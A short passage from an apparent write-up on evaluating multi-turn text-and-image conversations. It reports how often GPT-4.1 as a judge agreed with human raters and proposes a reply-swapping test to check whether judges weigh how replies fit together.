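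Chen and colleagues also asked existing models to score the conversations. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as people 64.9% of the time for single turns and 52.9% for whole conversations. Nearly all of this gap comes from one of the five whole-conversation criteria, the consistency of text and images, on which agreement was only 7%. Without it, the whole-conversation average is 64.4%. When GPT-4.1 had to choose between two options instead, it agreed with people 53.1% of the time on turns and 54.9% on conversations, both barely better than chance. Human annotators agreed with each other at similar rates on both, about 85% on turns and 82% on whole conversations.

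None of these experiments isolates pairs like the flight and the hotel, where each reply is good alone and only the combination is bad. A test could take conversations with two matching versions, such as all Friday and all Saturday, and swap their second replies to create mismatched versions. Each reply would then appear equally often in good and bad conversations. A model that scored turns separately and added the scores would get at most half of the comparisons between matching and mismatched versions right, so a model with higher accuracy would have to take into account how the replies fit together.
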